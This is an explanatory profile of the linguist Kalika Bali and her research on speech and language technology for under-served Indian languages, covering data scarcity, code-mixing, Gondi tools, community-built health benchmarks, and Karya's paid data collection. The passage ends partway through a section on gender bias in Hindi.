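# Kalika Bali: Language Technology for Under-Served Languages and the 2023 TIME100 AI List

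## Who is Kalika Bali, and why did TIME name her to its 2023 AI list?

Kalika Bali is a linguist who works on speech and language technology at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru. For more than two decades she has worked to make computers usable in languages that the technology industry has mostly overlooked, chiefly those of India. In September 2023 TIME put her on its first TIME100 AI list, which named the 100 people its editors considered most influential in artificial intelligence.

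She works in natural language processing (NLP), the field of building computer systems that handle human language. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and speech synthesis turns text into speech. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. All of these systems need data in the language they handle: text, recorded speech, and often annotations, such as labels marking nouns and verbs.

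A low-resource language has too little of this material for engineers to build technology in the usual way, however many people speak it. Gondi, a language of central India, is low-resource despite having around three million speakers, more than Welsh. On Microsoft Research's *Ideas* podcast, Bali stressed that the term does not mean that a language or its culture is poor. She thinks the shortage usually has a social cause, because the communities that speak these languages tend to be economically and politically marginalized. India has 22 official languages and more than 121 with at least 10,000 speakers each, but BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that NLP covered few of them at the time.

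### From phonetics to Microsoft

Bali calls herself "a linguist by training and a technologist by profession", a line from her TED talk that she explained in an interview for Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022). She had not planned on either career. Her first degree was in chemistry, she briefly tried journalism, and she came across linguistics while picking up a university application form for her sister. She applied herself, for both linguistics and ancient history. The entrance exams were on the same May day in Delhi, in a building with no electricity, and she took the linguistics exam in the morning but skipped the ancient history exam in the afternoon.

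Bali became a phonetician, a specialist in the sounds of speech. She went to York for doctoral studies and left to teach linguistics at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji. She told Microsoft Research that two older scholars shaped her interests. Ken Stevens of MIT introduced her to the mathematics behind speech, and Anvita Abbi, her professor in India, worked on endangered languages and helped her see why they were worth saving.

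Phonetics also led her into industry. Speech synthesis then relied on hand-written rules, and companies needed people who understood a language's sounds well enough to write those rules. A Belgian speech company that wanted to start work on Indian languages contacted her in Fiji. She worked in Belgium and London, moved through start-ups and other companies, and then joined Microsoft Research. In the *Ideas* episode, which Metacast's *Ideas* (2024) dates to 11 April 2024, she said she had joined "almost 18 years ago", which would be about 2006.

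The speech products Bali saw in Europe helped her decide what she wanted to do. Products in English, French and German made life easier or more fun for people who already had plenty of technology. She reasoned that the same products could matter far more in India, where people who read poorly could gain access to technology for the first time by talking to a machine that could respond.

Statistical models have since replaced the rules, but they needed a lot of data, which people had to collect and then label separately for each purpose, such as parts of speech or sentiment, before anyone could build anything. Bali now expects to save years of work through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a new language or task. Her team had some evidence for this before ChatGPT appeared, having fine-tuned a Hindi speech synthesiser to speak Gondi.

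Bali is probably now a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research. Her staff page, Microsoft Research's *Kalika Bali*, gives "Principal Researcher" under her name but "Senior Principal Researcher" in the text below it. A speaker biography, RegHorizon's *Kalika Bali*, also uses the senior title, while press copies of the 2023 TIME list use "Principal Researcher".

### The advice to work on German

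Early on, colleagues in technology told Bali that she would only marginalise herself by working on the world's most marginalised languages. Somebody even asked her why she didn't work on German instead of Hindi, the biggest language in India. She answered that German already had lots of people to solve its problems, while Hindi had nobody.

She describes two practical obstacles behind the advice. Researchers need to publish, and by her account no one would publish a paper that dealt only with Indian or low-resource languages. She also says that engineers at the big companies had forgotten that their English systems were built on data other people had gathered years before, and they could not imagine starting a language from nothing.

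This is Bali's own recollection, from her employer's podcast, and she gave no names or exact dates. But Mitesh Khapra, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, remembers the period in much the same way. According to Free Press Journal's *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?*, he told TIME in 2025 that fifteen years earlier an average Indian PhD student in language technology "would end up working on English problems".

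Conferences now run tracks and workshops on multilingual and low-resource work. Bali still hears a milder form of the old objection from people who regard work on very small languages as a "feel-good" exercise. She replies that it makes economic sense because some of these communities number in the millions, and that fifteen years ago no one thought Hindi was commercially viable either. That argument seems good for Gondi but weaker for Idu Mishmi, a language of north-east India with fewer than 15,000 speakers, whose community she has also worked with. The case for building technology for Idu Mishmi has to rest mostly on reasons other than a market.

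### What the laboratory is for

After TED posted her talk, some of the people who sent Bali hate mail asked why a Microsoft researcher was concerned with low-resource languages. Her description of the India lab in the Stanford interview partly explains why. Researchers there have to think about three kinds of impact. They should benefit Microsoft by working out what technology will look like in three to ten years, since the product groups already take care of the present. They should also advance science. Finally, they should affect society and find ways to measure that effect, an aim she calls specific to the India lab.

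The lab has no mandate to build products, and Bali compares it to a university computer science department without the teaching. A Microsoft product group may take up a result. If none does, the researchers can release the code for anyone to use, or look for an outside partner to bring the work to more people. Sometimes the lab turns a mature project into a separate organisation. Digital Green, which supports farmers, and Everwell, which works on tuberculosis monitoring, both started this way. So did Karya, a non-profit that pays people, mostly rural and on low incomes, to produce language data.

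The three aims sometimes conflict. The Idu Mishmi community wanted a dictionary app for their phones, which Bali says is "zero research" from an NLP point of view. She thinks it was still the right thing to build. A lab that judged its staff only on papers would have trouble justifying it.

Outside the lab, Bali has served on government and other committees that work on Indian language technology and on standards for speech and language data, according to an older Microsoft biography that Indiaspora (2023) quoted in its report on the TIME list.

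### How TIME made its list

TIME published the list on 7 September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, editor in chief Sam Jacobs (2023) writes that the magazine's editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, then narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100 people. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said they wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators around the world who were trying to use AI to address social problems.

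Jacobs also disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, have invested in AI start-ups, as has Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs. Clara Shih, who was on the list, was then chief executive of Salesforce AI. TIME disclosed no comparable connection between its owners and Bali.

The list names 100 people in 97 entries, because three entries are pairs. TIME sorted them into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper that reprinted nearly all the names, counted 43 corporate leaders and founders, and 41 women and nonbinary people. Its reprint and the copy in NRI Affairs both list Bali under Thinkers. That category also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

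A notice in Microsoft Research's *News & features* lists Bali and three others among the 100 as Microsoft people. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Jaime Teevan, a chief scientist, were both Leaders. Kate Crawford was a Thinker like Bali, though the Daily Tribune's copy of the list gives her post at the University of Southern California and doesn't mention Microsoft. Manu Chopra, the chief executive of Karya, and Pelonomi Moiloa, who co-founded and runs Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language technology for African languages, worked on much the same problem as Bali. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) lists both as Innovators.

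### The reasons for choosing Bali

Jacobs does not mention Bali in his account of the selection, and Bali fits Bajekal's three groups a little awkwardly because she works for a company but does not run one. The nearest match is the innovators with a social purpose. According to her Microsoft Research page, TIME featured her for "ongoing efforts to break down language barriers" and for making AI more inclusive. That September, Gulf News' *Time magazine's 1st-ever top 100 AI list honours many Indian talents* similarly described her as someone who had spent several years working on language barriers in technology.

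TIME's staff also knew her already. The correspondent Billy Perrigo had spoken to Bali for a cover story on Karya that July, and had travelled to Karnataka to interview Chopra for it. He later wrote Chopra's entry on the list. His reporting probably played a part in Bali's selection, although no one at TIME has said so.

This limits what anyone can conclude from Bali's selection, though it doesn't make her a poor choice. Jacobs gives no scoring rule, so an outsider can't check whether Bali had more influence than a researcher the editors left off. The editors also set out to cover industry, ethics and social uses, so a person's chances depended partly on whether they wanted that person's subject represented. Whether they approved of the person's work probably mattered too. Jacobs called the group a map of "power centers", while TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, said in the Gulf News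 report that the magazine's mission was to highlight people who make the world better and more equitable. Bali fits Sibley's description much better than Jacobs's.

The selection is decent evidence that reporters who had spent months asking around decided the exclusion of most languages belonged in an account of AI in 2023, and that Bali was one of the people to represent it. She says there was a time when nobody would publish papers on the subject, so this is a real change in its standing. The selection doesn't show whether her work changed what other researchers study, what companies build or what speakers of Gondi can do with a phone. That would take other evidence, such as citations, adoption and use.

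### Khapra in 2025, Raghavan in 2026

TIME has since picked other people who build technology for Indian languages. Khapra, the IIT Madras professor who remembered students drifting into English, joined the list in 2025. He co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source project that makes datasets, models and tools for Indian languages. According to DT Next's *Meet the IIT Madras prof named by TIME*, his team recorded thousands of hours of speech in all 22 official languages, across nearly 500 districts. Three years before Khapra's selection, Bali had pointed to AI4Bharat when a Stanford student asked her why other widely spoken languages had nothing like the English models.

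TIME's case for Khapra was unusually concrete. In a profile quoted by Connected to India, the magazine wrote that nearly every Indian start-up working on voice technology for the country's languages relies on his team's datasets "in one way or another". Somebody could test this claim about his influence by asking the start-ups. The reason given on Bali's own page, her efforts against language barriers, is too general to test that way.

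Vivek Raghavan followed on the 2026 list, which TIME published on 27 August. He had worked on the technology behind Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, before he co-founded Sarvam AI, which builds systems for India's many languages and cultures (Business Today, 2026). Sarvam has venture capital from Lightspeed and Peak XV, and an earlier profile in Business Today (2026) described it as a challenger to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in India. Three choices by one magazine are too few to prove a trend, but Sarvam could hardly have raised that money if investors still thought of Indian languages the way Bali's colleagues once thought of Hindi.

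## Why does language technology fail most languages, and what has her research found?

People speak thousands of languages, but speech technology supports just over a hundred. Bali (2021) started from that gap in her TED talk, *The giant leaps in language technology*. According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the talk, she illustrated how much data the usual methods take with a 2017 Microsoft speech system that learned from 200 million transcribed words and a 2018 English–Chinese translation system that used 18 million pairs of sentences.

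In her Stanford interview, Bali called the shortage a "chicken and egg problem". Developers train their models on text from the internet, where English dominates, so English gets good models and languages with little text online get weak ones or none. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which Bali co-wrote, adds that speakers may drift towards a language in which the technology works. If they do, they will write even less in their own language, leaving even less text to train the next model.

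A lack of tests makes the weakness hard to see. In 2022 Bali reckoned that developers who claimed a model covered more than a hundred languages might have test data for only the top 50. For the rest, nobody knows how badly the model performs until people try to use it. She was also irritated by researchers who pursue one or two more points on a benchmark (a fixed test for scoring models) without asking whether the gain has any effect in the real world.

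Even a language with plenty of data can lack the right data for a particular task. Video Highlight's summary includes VideoKheti, a project to help Hindi-speaking farmers search for agricultural videos. The first model did poorly because the recordings contained insect noise at night. The agricultural centres also used formal terms for things that women farmers called by other names.

### Six classes of language

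Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch and Somali. The two are not wildly different in size, with about 29 million native speakers for Dutch and about 18 million for Somali, but Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. In the two catalogues of language data that the team searched, Dutch had 69 entries and Somali had two.

The team sorted languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data, such as speech with a transcript, by counting the datasets in those two catalogues, and unlabelled data, meaning plain text, by counting Wikipedia pages.

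| Class | Languages | Share of languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | 2,191 | 88.17% | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | 222 | 8.93% | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | 19 | 0.76% | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | 28 | 1.13% | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4, "Underdogs" | 18 | 0.72% | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
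| 5, "Winners" | 7 | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

On the Microsoft Research podcast, Bali recalled the paper's classification as five categories with five languages in the top one, but the paper has six categories with seven languages in the top one. The categories cover only 2,485 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so the table probably understates how many have almost no resources.

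In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world*, a set of slides on their study, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) put Gondi and Mundari in class 0, Assamese in class 1, Konkani in class 2, Tamil and Marathi in class 3, and Hindi in only class 4. Bengali is in class 4 on the slides but class 3 in the paper, which suggests that the class boundaries shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

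The two kinds of data matter because of pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from plain text and then needs much less labelled data for a particular task. Pre-training helps class 3 languages most, since they have a lot of text online but few labelled datasets. It does nothing for class 0 languages, which have almost no text, labelled or unlabelled. Bali and her co-authors thought that lifting those languages into the digital world would be "probably impossible".

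The method is crude in places. It counts each dataset as one unit regardless of size, because hours of speech and pairs of translated sentences have no common measure. The team also left out some large collections, such as the word database PanLex, to keep to the catalogues that NLP researchers mostly use. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how much effort people had put into a language by 2020 than to how much material existed.

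Joshi and colleagues then checked which languages researchers wrote about. They ranked languages by the number of papers that mentioned them at each conference, then scored each class by the harmonic mean of its languages' ranks, so a lower score means more attention. At ACL, one of the field's leading conferences, class 5 scored 3, class 3 scored 63 and class 0 scored 725. Scores at LREC, a conference on language resources, were lower than at ACL for every class except class 0, which scored 811.

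The team measured how evenly each year's papers were spread over languages using entropy, which is low when a few languages get most of the mentions and higher when the mentions are more spread out. Entropy rose markedly at ACL, LREC and two other conferences in the 2010s. That fits Bali's memory of a field that gradually became more open to work like hers.

The authors feared that giving low-resource languages their own conference tracks would marginalise those languages further. They wanted every author to say whether their method works across a range of languages. By 2024, Bali was citing the new tracks as progress. The fear still looks reasonable, given that Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found that the field's recent gains in diversity were concentrated in areas such as fairness and ethics, with little change in its core subjects.

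### "Chaloing"

Hindi has much more data than Gondi, but language technology still has trouble with it when people mix it with other languages, as they do at home. Using two or more languages within one sentence is called code-mixing. Bali told Microsoft Research that by some estimates half the world talks this way, and that people need to be fairly fluent in both languages to do it. She uses "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences, though researchers often use the term for both.

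Her example for the Stanford students was "chaloing". *Chalo* is Hindi for "walk", and the ending is English.

A single system has to handle Hindi and English together when a sentence mixes them. If separate systems ran side by side, another program would first have to find which parts of the sentence belong to each language. That is hard in speech, and in chats people often type Hindi in Roman letters, so the script doesn't show which language it is either. In "chaloing", the language changes within a single word, and the English system would receive only "-ing".

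Mixing languages within a sentence also follows rules, and *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching* (Bhat, Choudhury and Bali, 2016) turned two linguistic theories of those rules into working computer models. Under the equivalence constraint, speakers switch only at points where both languages put the words in the same order. Under the matrix-language theory, one language supplies the sentence's grammatical frame and the other supplies words to go in it.

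In mixed Hindi and English, "office *mein*" means "in the office". English puts "in" before the noun and Hindi puts *mein* after it, so a strict reading of the equivalence constraint forbids a switch between the two words. The matrix-language theory allows the switch because "office" is an English noun in a Hindi frame. Bhat and colleagues concluded that each theory permits some sentences that bilingual people wouldn't say and rules out some that they would.

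Rules like these were still good enough for making training data. Bali's team built tools that take parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) and generate mixed-language sentences that the grammar allows. The pairs show which words correspond, and the rules limit where a sentence can switch languages.

Large models may have made part of this work unnecessary. In 2022 Bali said that a model pre-trained on enough of two languages seemed to do very well after a little further training on text that mixed them, and in 2024 she thought code-mixing "might be an easier problem". But *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025), a paper on Indian financial chatbots, describes many leading LLMs as poor at mixed-language input. This remark comes from its survey of earlier work, not from a measurement, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

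### Do people want a chatbot that mixes?

In *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems*, Bawa, Choudhury and Bali (2018) studied text conversations between people and bots and found three distinct groups of users, with different attitudes to mixing languages. People's preferences also depended on how fluently the bot mixed languages and whether it mixed them when they did.

Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) followed this up in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* by testing three kinds of bot. One never mixed languages, one always did, and one used what they called a nudge, dropping subtle hints of a second language and continuing only if the user joined in. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes a Hindi–English experiment from 2020, evidently this one, as a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person behind the scenes helped to run the bot. The experiment therefore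 tested what people wanted from a code-mixing chatbot, whether or not the software of the time could do it.

The users strongly preferred bots that mixed languages. That sounds more unanimous than the 2018 result, but the nudge helps reconcile the two, because a bot that follows the user's lead will soon stop bothering someone who dislikes mixing. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of people who mix four languages, describes the nudge as a low-risk policy for designers.

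Later experiments support the point about fluency. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people completed a map task with a bot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable. They enjoyed it less and did worse at it when the bot mixed at random or produced phrases such as "la fork", which uses a feminine article although the Spanish word for fork is masculine. A company that adds clumsy mixing to its chatbot could easily make it worse than a chatbot that uses one language.

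*Beyond Bilingual* also cites earlier evidence that multilingual users assume a bot speaks one language and adjust to what they expect it to understand. A company that sees little language mixing in its chat logs may therefore wrongly conclude that nobody wants it, when users are avoiding it because they don't expect the bot to understand. Most of these studies involve languages with a lot of data, so they provide little evidence about how a Gondi speaker would mix Gondi and Hindi.

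### A Hindi voice for Gondi

Bali's team was short of Gondi data and had no Gondi speech synthesiser, so it used a fine-tuned Hindi one, which by her account "worked for Gondi". The two languages are spoken in neighbouring areas but are unrelated. Gondi is Dravidian, like Tamil, and Hindi is Indo-Aryan.

The voice went into Adivasi Radio, an Android app that read Gondi news and stories aloud for people who could not read them. In *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language*, Mehta, Santy and colleagues (2020) call the voice a "bootstrapped Devanagari text-to-speech system"; Devanagari is the script that Hindi uses. They describe no listening test, so the evidence that the voice worked comes mostly from Bali's own account.

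It could have worked because a synthesiser has to turn letters into sounds, and Bali says that almost all Indian languages have a close match between the two. A Hindi system can therefore make a fair attempt at pronouncing Gondi text written in Devanagari without any information about Gondi words or grammar.

Translation needs both, and the borrowing worked less well there. In the project's second paper, *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022), Mehta, Diddee and colleagues had 26,240 usable sentence pairs, compared with 18 million for the English–Chinese system in Bali's talk. They fine-tuned mT5, a model pre-trained on text in many languages, to translate in both directions. On BLEU, which measures how closely the output overlaps with a human translation, the small version of mT5 scored 30.9 from Gondi into Hindi but only 14.3 from Hindi into Gondi.

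BLEU scores for two different output languages aren't strictly comparable, but the explanation is plausible. mT5's original training text was 1.21% Hindi and contained no Gondi, so the model had a head start in producing Hindi. Annotators also found Hindi words in the Gondi output, and Gondi words formed on Hindi patterns. The researchers suspect that the shared script, which made the borrowed voice possible, caused some of this.

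Three Gondi speakers gave the translator's output an average of 63 out of 100, which the team took to mean that the sense came through with noticeable errors. The team also shrank a larger version from 2.28 gigabytes to 400 megabytes, small enough to run offline on a cheap phone, and its score fell only from 15.6 to 13.8. Dialect was a harder problem because the training sentences came from at least three dialects, and the output did not fully suit speakers of any of them.

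Bali does not think that language family alone determines which language to borrow from. She told the Stanford students that Spanish is sometimes a better starting point than Hindi for an Indian language, because of its regular spelling or the way its words agree in gender and number. Joshi and colleagues cite an earlier multilingual system that had to match English sentences with their translations. Its error rate was about 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic, though both are Semitic languages. They attribute Amharic's high error rate to grammatical features that the better-resourced languages lack. Arabic also has far more data, which could account for much of the difference by itself.

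The app had mixed results. In its first month, seven people translated 601 words and sentences, and one of them did 493. Between March and June 2020, 164 people translated 17,756 sentences, although staff at a partner organisation did much of the work and only 10,105 of the sentences were usable. Few users paid much attention to the Gondi stories and news. Most users were bilingual and already had more to read and watch in Hindi.

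That is a disappointing result for an app meant to widen access to information, but users had to know Hindi to translate, so the app attracted the Gondi speakers who least needed a Gondi voice. Its effect on people who speak only Gondi is unknown.

### Testing models on real health questions

The lack of tests became more urgent when LLMs arrived. Bali was one of twelve authors of *MEGA*, a 2023 multilingual evaluation of generative AI. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. Two years later, she and Sunayana Sitaram, another *MEGA* author, worked on a different kind of test, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). The paper criticizes many multilingual benchmarks for being translations of English ones. A good medical exam question in Hindi, for example, may still be nothing like what a patient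 would ask.

Their community-centred method, Samiksha, has speakers of the languages help decide what to test. The team first interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Then 15 people recruited through Karya wrote 810 questions, split equally between Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another had dengue and asked about papaya leaves.

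Three models answered every question: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Sarvam AI's Sarvam-M. The researchers wrote no reference answers, partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. Twenty-three native speakers rated each response for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and compared the responses in pairs. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, used as automated judges, did the same.

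Human raters scored Qwen3 slightly above Sarvam-M and put Llama last, so Sarvam-M, an Indian company's model, had no clear advantage in Indian languages. The automated judges also put Llama last, but they gave nearly everything close to full marks. The human raters gave lower and much more varied scores, and they penalised missing information and subtle errors that the automated judges did not.

On individual answers, the two automated judges' scores correlated moderately with each other (about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with human ratings (about 0.13). In the paired comparisons, GPT-4o's judgments favoured Sarvam-M, while human judgments and Sarvam-M's own favoured Qwen3.

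Hamna and colleagues conclude that software can help rank models but can't replace human raters. This seems right for health advice, though part of the wide spread in the human scores could be ordinary disagreement between raters, which would also lower the correlation. The raters found accuracy hard to judge, and the study asked only for their general impression of it. A high score therefore means that an answer seemed trustworthy to a native speaker, not that a doctor approved it. The people who wrote the questions were 19 to 36 years old, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so older people in villages might well ask different questions.

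Samiksha shows that by 2025 several models could answer everyday health questions in three Indian languages well enough for native speakers to disagree over which was best. In 2022, Bali had still been hoping for baseline models. Samiksha can't show how far Indian languages still trail English, because it had no English questions for comparison. It ran from June to August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

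Coverage has extended further down the table than Joshi and colleagues expected. According to India's Press Information Bureau, Adi Vaani, a translation platform for tribal languages that dates from 2024, covers Gondi and Mundari, the two examples of class 0 in the 2020 slides. Vikaspedia's *Adi Vaani* adds that the trial version includes speech recognition and speech synthesis, and that it uses the Gondi spoken in Chhattisgarh. Gondi speakers in Telangana, to the south, have trouble following the central dialects, so the platform may not be much use to them even though it officially supports Gondi.

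## How does she think language data should be collected, and what has Karya shown?

Bali wants researchers to find out what a community needs before they collect its data or build anything for it. She and Monojit Choudhury, a former colleague at Microsoft Research India, adapted a method for this from design thinking. Its four steps, which she described on the Microsoft Research podcast, are discover, design, develop and deploy.

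In the discover step, researchers talk to speakers and observe them to learn what would help. In the design step, they plan a system with the people who will use it. Bali gives the example of the many apps that verify new users by phone number. Many women in India have no number of their own, and others may not feel safe giving theirs out, so designers need to give them another way to sign in. The team does the last two steps together, building something quickly, letting people use it, seeing where it fails and trying again.

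### A dictionary for Idu Mishmi

Bali's main example of the discover step is the dictionary app that the Idu Mishmi community asked for. Her team had begun by talking about what they could build, and researchers tend to think first of machine translation and speech recognition.

In the Stanford interview, she explained why the speakers wanted a dictionary instead. The state government had agreed that primary schools could teach in Idu Mishmi, but the teachers had almost nothing written in it, and a speech system would have done little to help with that. People had been using Roman letters. Some scholars had devised a script based on the phonetic alphabet, but only part of the community accepted it. Most speakers already had smartphones and good English or Hindi, and they told the team they didn't want their lives changed but did want other people to know that they and their language existed.

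This was a fairly easy case, because the community had approached Microsoft itself and knew what a phone could do. In *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021) considered harder cases, in which people have used little technology and may not know what they could ask for. They suggest borrowing survey methods from economics, in which people choose between imaginary products and researchers work out from the choices which features matter to them. One of their examples is a choice between a $100 spell checker in the person's own language and a $30 voice search in English. Prices seem an awkward measure of need here, since a poor person may badly need something but be able to pay almost nothing for it.

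The answer may also disappoint the researchers, because a speaker of a minority language might prefer technology in the majority language, since it leads to better jobs. Mukhija and colleagues think it would be futile and overreaching to push the minority language on them. At Stanford, Bali said much the same about dialects. She thinks people who enjoy the advantages of a prestigious language can't leave the job of preserving the others to those who speak them.

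In 2022 the same three authors and Harshita Diddee submitted a paper on the subject to COMPASS, a conference where many reviewers study how people use computers. By Bali's account, *The Six Conundrums of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Social Good* examines the dilemmas that NLP researchers face in this work and which of them can be solved. Almost all the reviewers asked whether people in NLP really didn't think about such things already. They accepted the paper, but Bali thought the question "said a lot" about her field.

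### One rupee a sentence

Karya began as a way to provide income. Vivek Seshadri, another of Bali's colleagues, wanted to bring crowdwork (small paid digital tasks) to people who had no access to it. *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately rural Indians could digitise handwritten Hindi and Marathi words on a phone. Bali, who needed data for many languages, suggested to Seshadri that the same people could produce it.

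She and nine colleagues tried this with Marathi speech in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel et al., 2020). They recruited 12 people in Amale, a tribal village with no mobile signal, 12 in a slum in Kolhapur where most families had a member with leprosy, and, for comparison, 12 engineering students in Mumbai. An app displayed sentences from children's stories, with hand-drawn buttons for recording, listening and moving on. It stored the recordings on the phone, and the researchers came back for them two weeks later. They paid one rupee a sentence, or 3,000 rupees (about $45) per person, and collected 109 hours of speech.

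Many of the students called the work boring, but nobody in the village or the slum did. People there sat together and took turns at the same sentence, and younger relatives helped older ones who had never used a smartphone. One woman in Amale had been picking up the newspapers that traders wrapped samosas in because she had nothing else to read in Marathi.

Abraham and colleagues had no good Marathi speech recogniser to check the recordings, so they adapted a Hindi one. After they fine-tuned it on part of the new data, it matched 82% of the villagers' recordings to the text, 77% of those from the slum and 71% of the students'. The study was small, but they found no sign that people new to smartphones made worse recordings than the students whom researchers usually hire.

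### How Karya works

Seshadri, Manu Chopra and Safiya Husain made Karya an independent non-profit in 2021, with a grant from Microsoft Research. It sells data to technology companies and other clients at the market rate, covers its costs and passes the rest to low-income workers. According to TIME, Karya initially opened the app to anyone, and the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now gives access codes to local non-profits, which hand them out according to income and diversity requirements.

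In 2023, Billy Perrigo reported for TIME on a project in Karnataka that was collecting Kannada speech for an app about tuberculosis. Workers read sentences aloud into their phones. Karya paid them within hours and added a 50% bonus once it had confirmed the recordings were accurate. Chandrika, a 30-year-old teacher, had 184 rupees in her bank account before she started. She earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours' work, roughly what she had left from a month's teaching after bus fares to school.

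Workers also receive all the revenue when Karya resells a dataset, divided in proportion to the hours each person worked. For example, a worker who did six of a dataset's 600 hours would get 1% of each resale, or 10,000 rupees if a company paid a million. When TIME visited, Karya had paid about 4,000 workers $116,000 in royalties, an average of $29 each, but none of the workers Perrigo met had received any yet.

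### Twenty times the minimum, or a little over it?

Accounts of Karya's pay differ widely, including those Bali has given or co-written. In May 2022 she told the Stanford students that Karya based the price of each task on the state minimum wage and paid above it. In July 2023 TIME reported a $5 hourly minimum, nearly 20 times the legal minimum. Bali said in April 2024 that Karya paid "a little over" the minimum. That June she and ten co-authors published *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), a study of gender bias that gives the figure as 20 times the minimum.

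Some of the gap may come from how people make the comparison. In the Marathi study, the researchers compared the 3,000 rupees they paid each person with Maharashtra's minimum of 2,814 rupees for two weeks of eight-hour days, so by that measure they paid slightly over the minimum. But each person recorded only about three hours of speech. Even someone who needed 30 hours to do it would have earned 100 rupees an hour, about four times the minimum. Bali may have been thinking of a comparison like this, though she didn't say so. TIME's figure is the most convincing for 2023 because anyone can check it against Chandrika's payment and hours, but it covers only one project.

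Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) gives total wages but no hourly rate, so it doesn't show what Karya now pays per hour. By January 2026 Karya had signed up 134,565 workers, 58.1% of them women, and had paid $3.2 million in wages since it began, or about $24 per worker. In mid-2023 the average was about $27, based on nearly $800,000 in wages and some 30,000 workers. Karya has therefore grown mainly by reaching more people, although the newer average probably includes many who signed up but did little work.

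### On the roof at night

*Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth et al., 2022), a qualitative study Bali co-wrote, found that low-income women in India struggled to get their families' permission to do phone work and often had to hide it. Bali and her colleagues had expected this work to suit women whose families didn't let them go out to a job. It took a toll on the women's physical and emotional wellbeing, but it also gave them more confidence and autonomy.

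Bali told the Stanford students that the women could start only after finishing the housework and had no private place to record. Some recorded in the bathroom, or on the roof at night while everyone slept. Many didn't tell their families, and those who did met reactions ranging from anger to jokes about the new earner in the house.

They carried on partly because the money was their own and partly to show that they were useful. One woman had always heard, at school and elsewhere, that her dialect was lower class. Recording it for pay convinced her there was nothing wrong with it.

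Bali knows that software can't change how a family treats a woman's work, but she doesn't think this excuses technologists from trying to help. She suggests features that keep the work private, and forums where women can discuss tasks and help each other. Women elsewhere seem to want something similar. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), 66% of the women crowdworkers surveyed wanted more online connection and community.

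### Whose voice will the phone use?

Bali's team once collected speech in Odia, a language of eastern India. The team told the women making the recordings that phones already had voice assistants, and that their recordings would help create one for Odia. Most of the women took this to mean that the assistant would speak in their own voices, and that they would be telling callers about their language, state and culture.

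Bali calls the team's explanation "fairly simple and not incorrect", which makes this a difficult problem for informed consent. The women were willing to take part, but they agreed to something that was not going to happen. A signature would not have revealed the mistake, so the team would have had to ask the women what they thought would happen to the recordings.

Karya faces the same difficulty. Chopra told TIME that it works best to tell workers they are "teaching the computer to speak Kannada", which could easily leave them with the same idea as the women in Odisha. This explanation also leaves out that Karya planned to sell the tuberculosis recordings to AI companies with no particular interest in tuberculosis. In 2025 Karya worked with the Aapti Institute on a code of conduct that covers informed consent, and it says it already uses the code to review its own practice.

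### Gender bias in Hindi

TIME reported that Bali had written prompts for Karya's workers to read aloud, avoiding stereotypes such as doctors being men and nurses being women. It did not report any test of whether systems trained on the recordings were less biased. Bali thinks most research on gender bias relies on Western ideas and on English, and applies poorly to India. Hindi, for example, has no exact word for "bias", and the usual words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion.

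Hada and colleagues first looked for biased Hindi sentences with methods that other researchers had used for English and Chinese, then read samples of what they found.

| Method | Sentences that were biased |
|---|---|
| Searching Hindi text for sentences similar to biased English ones | 20% |
| Translating biased English sentences | 24% |
| Translating biased Chinese sentences | 33% |
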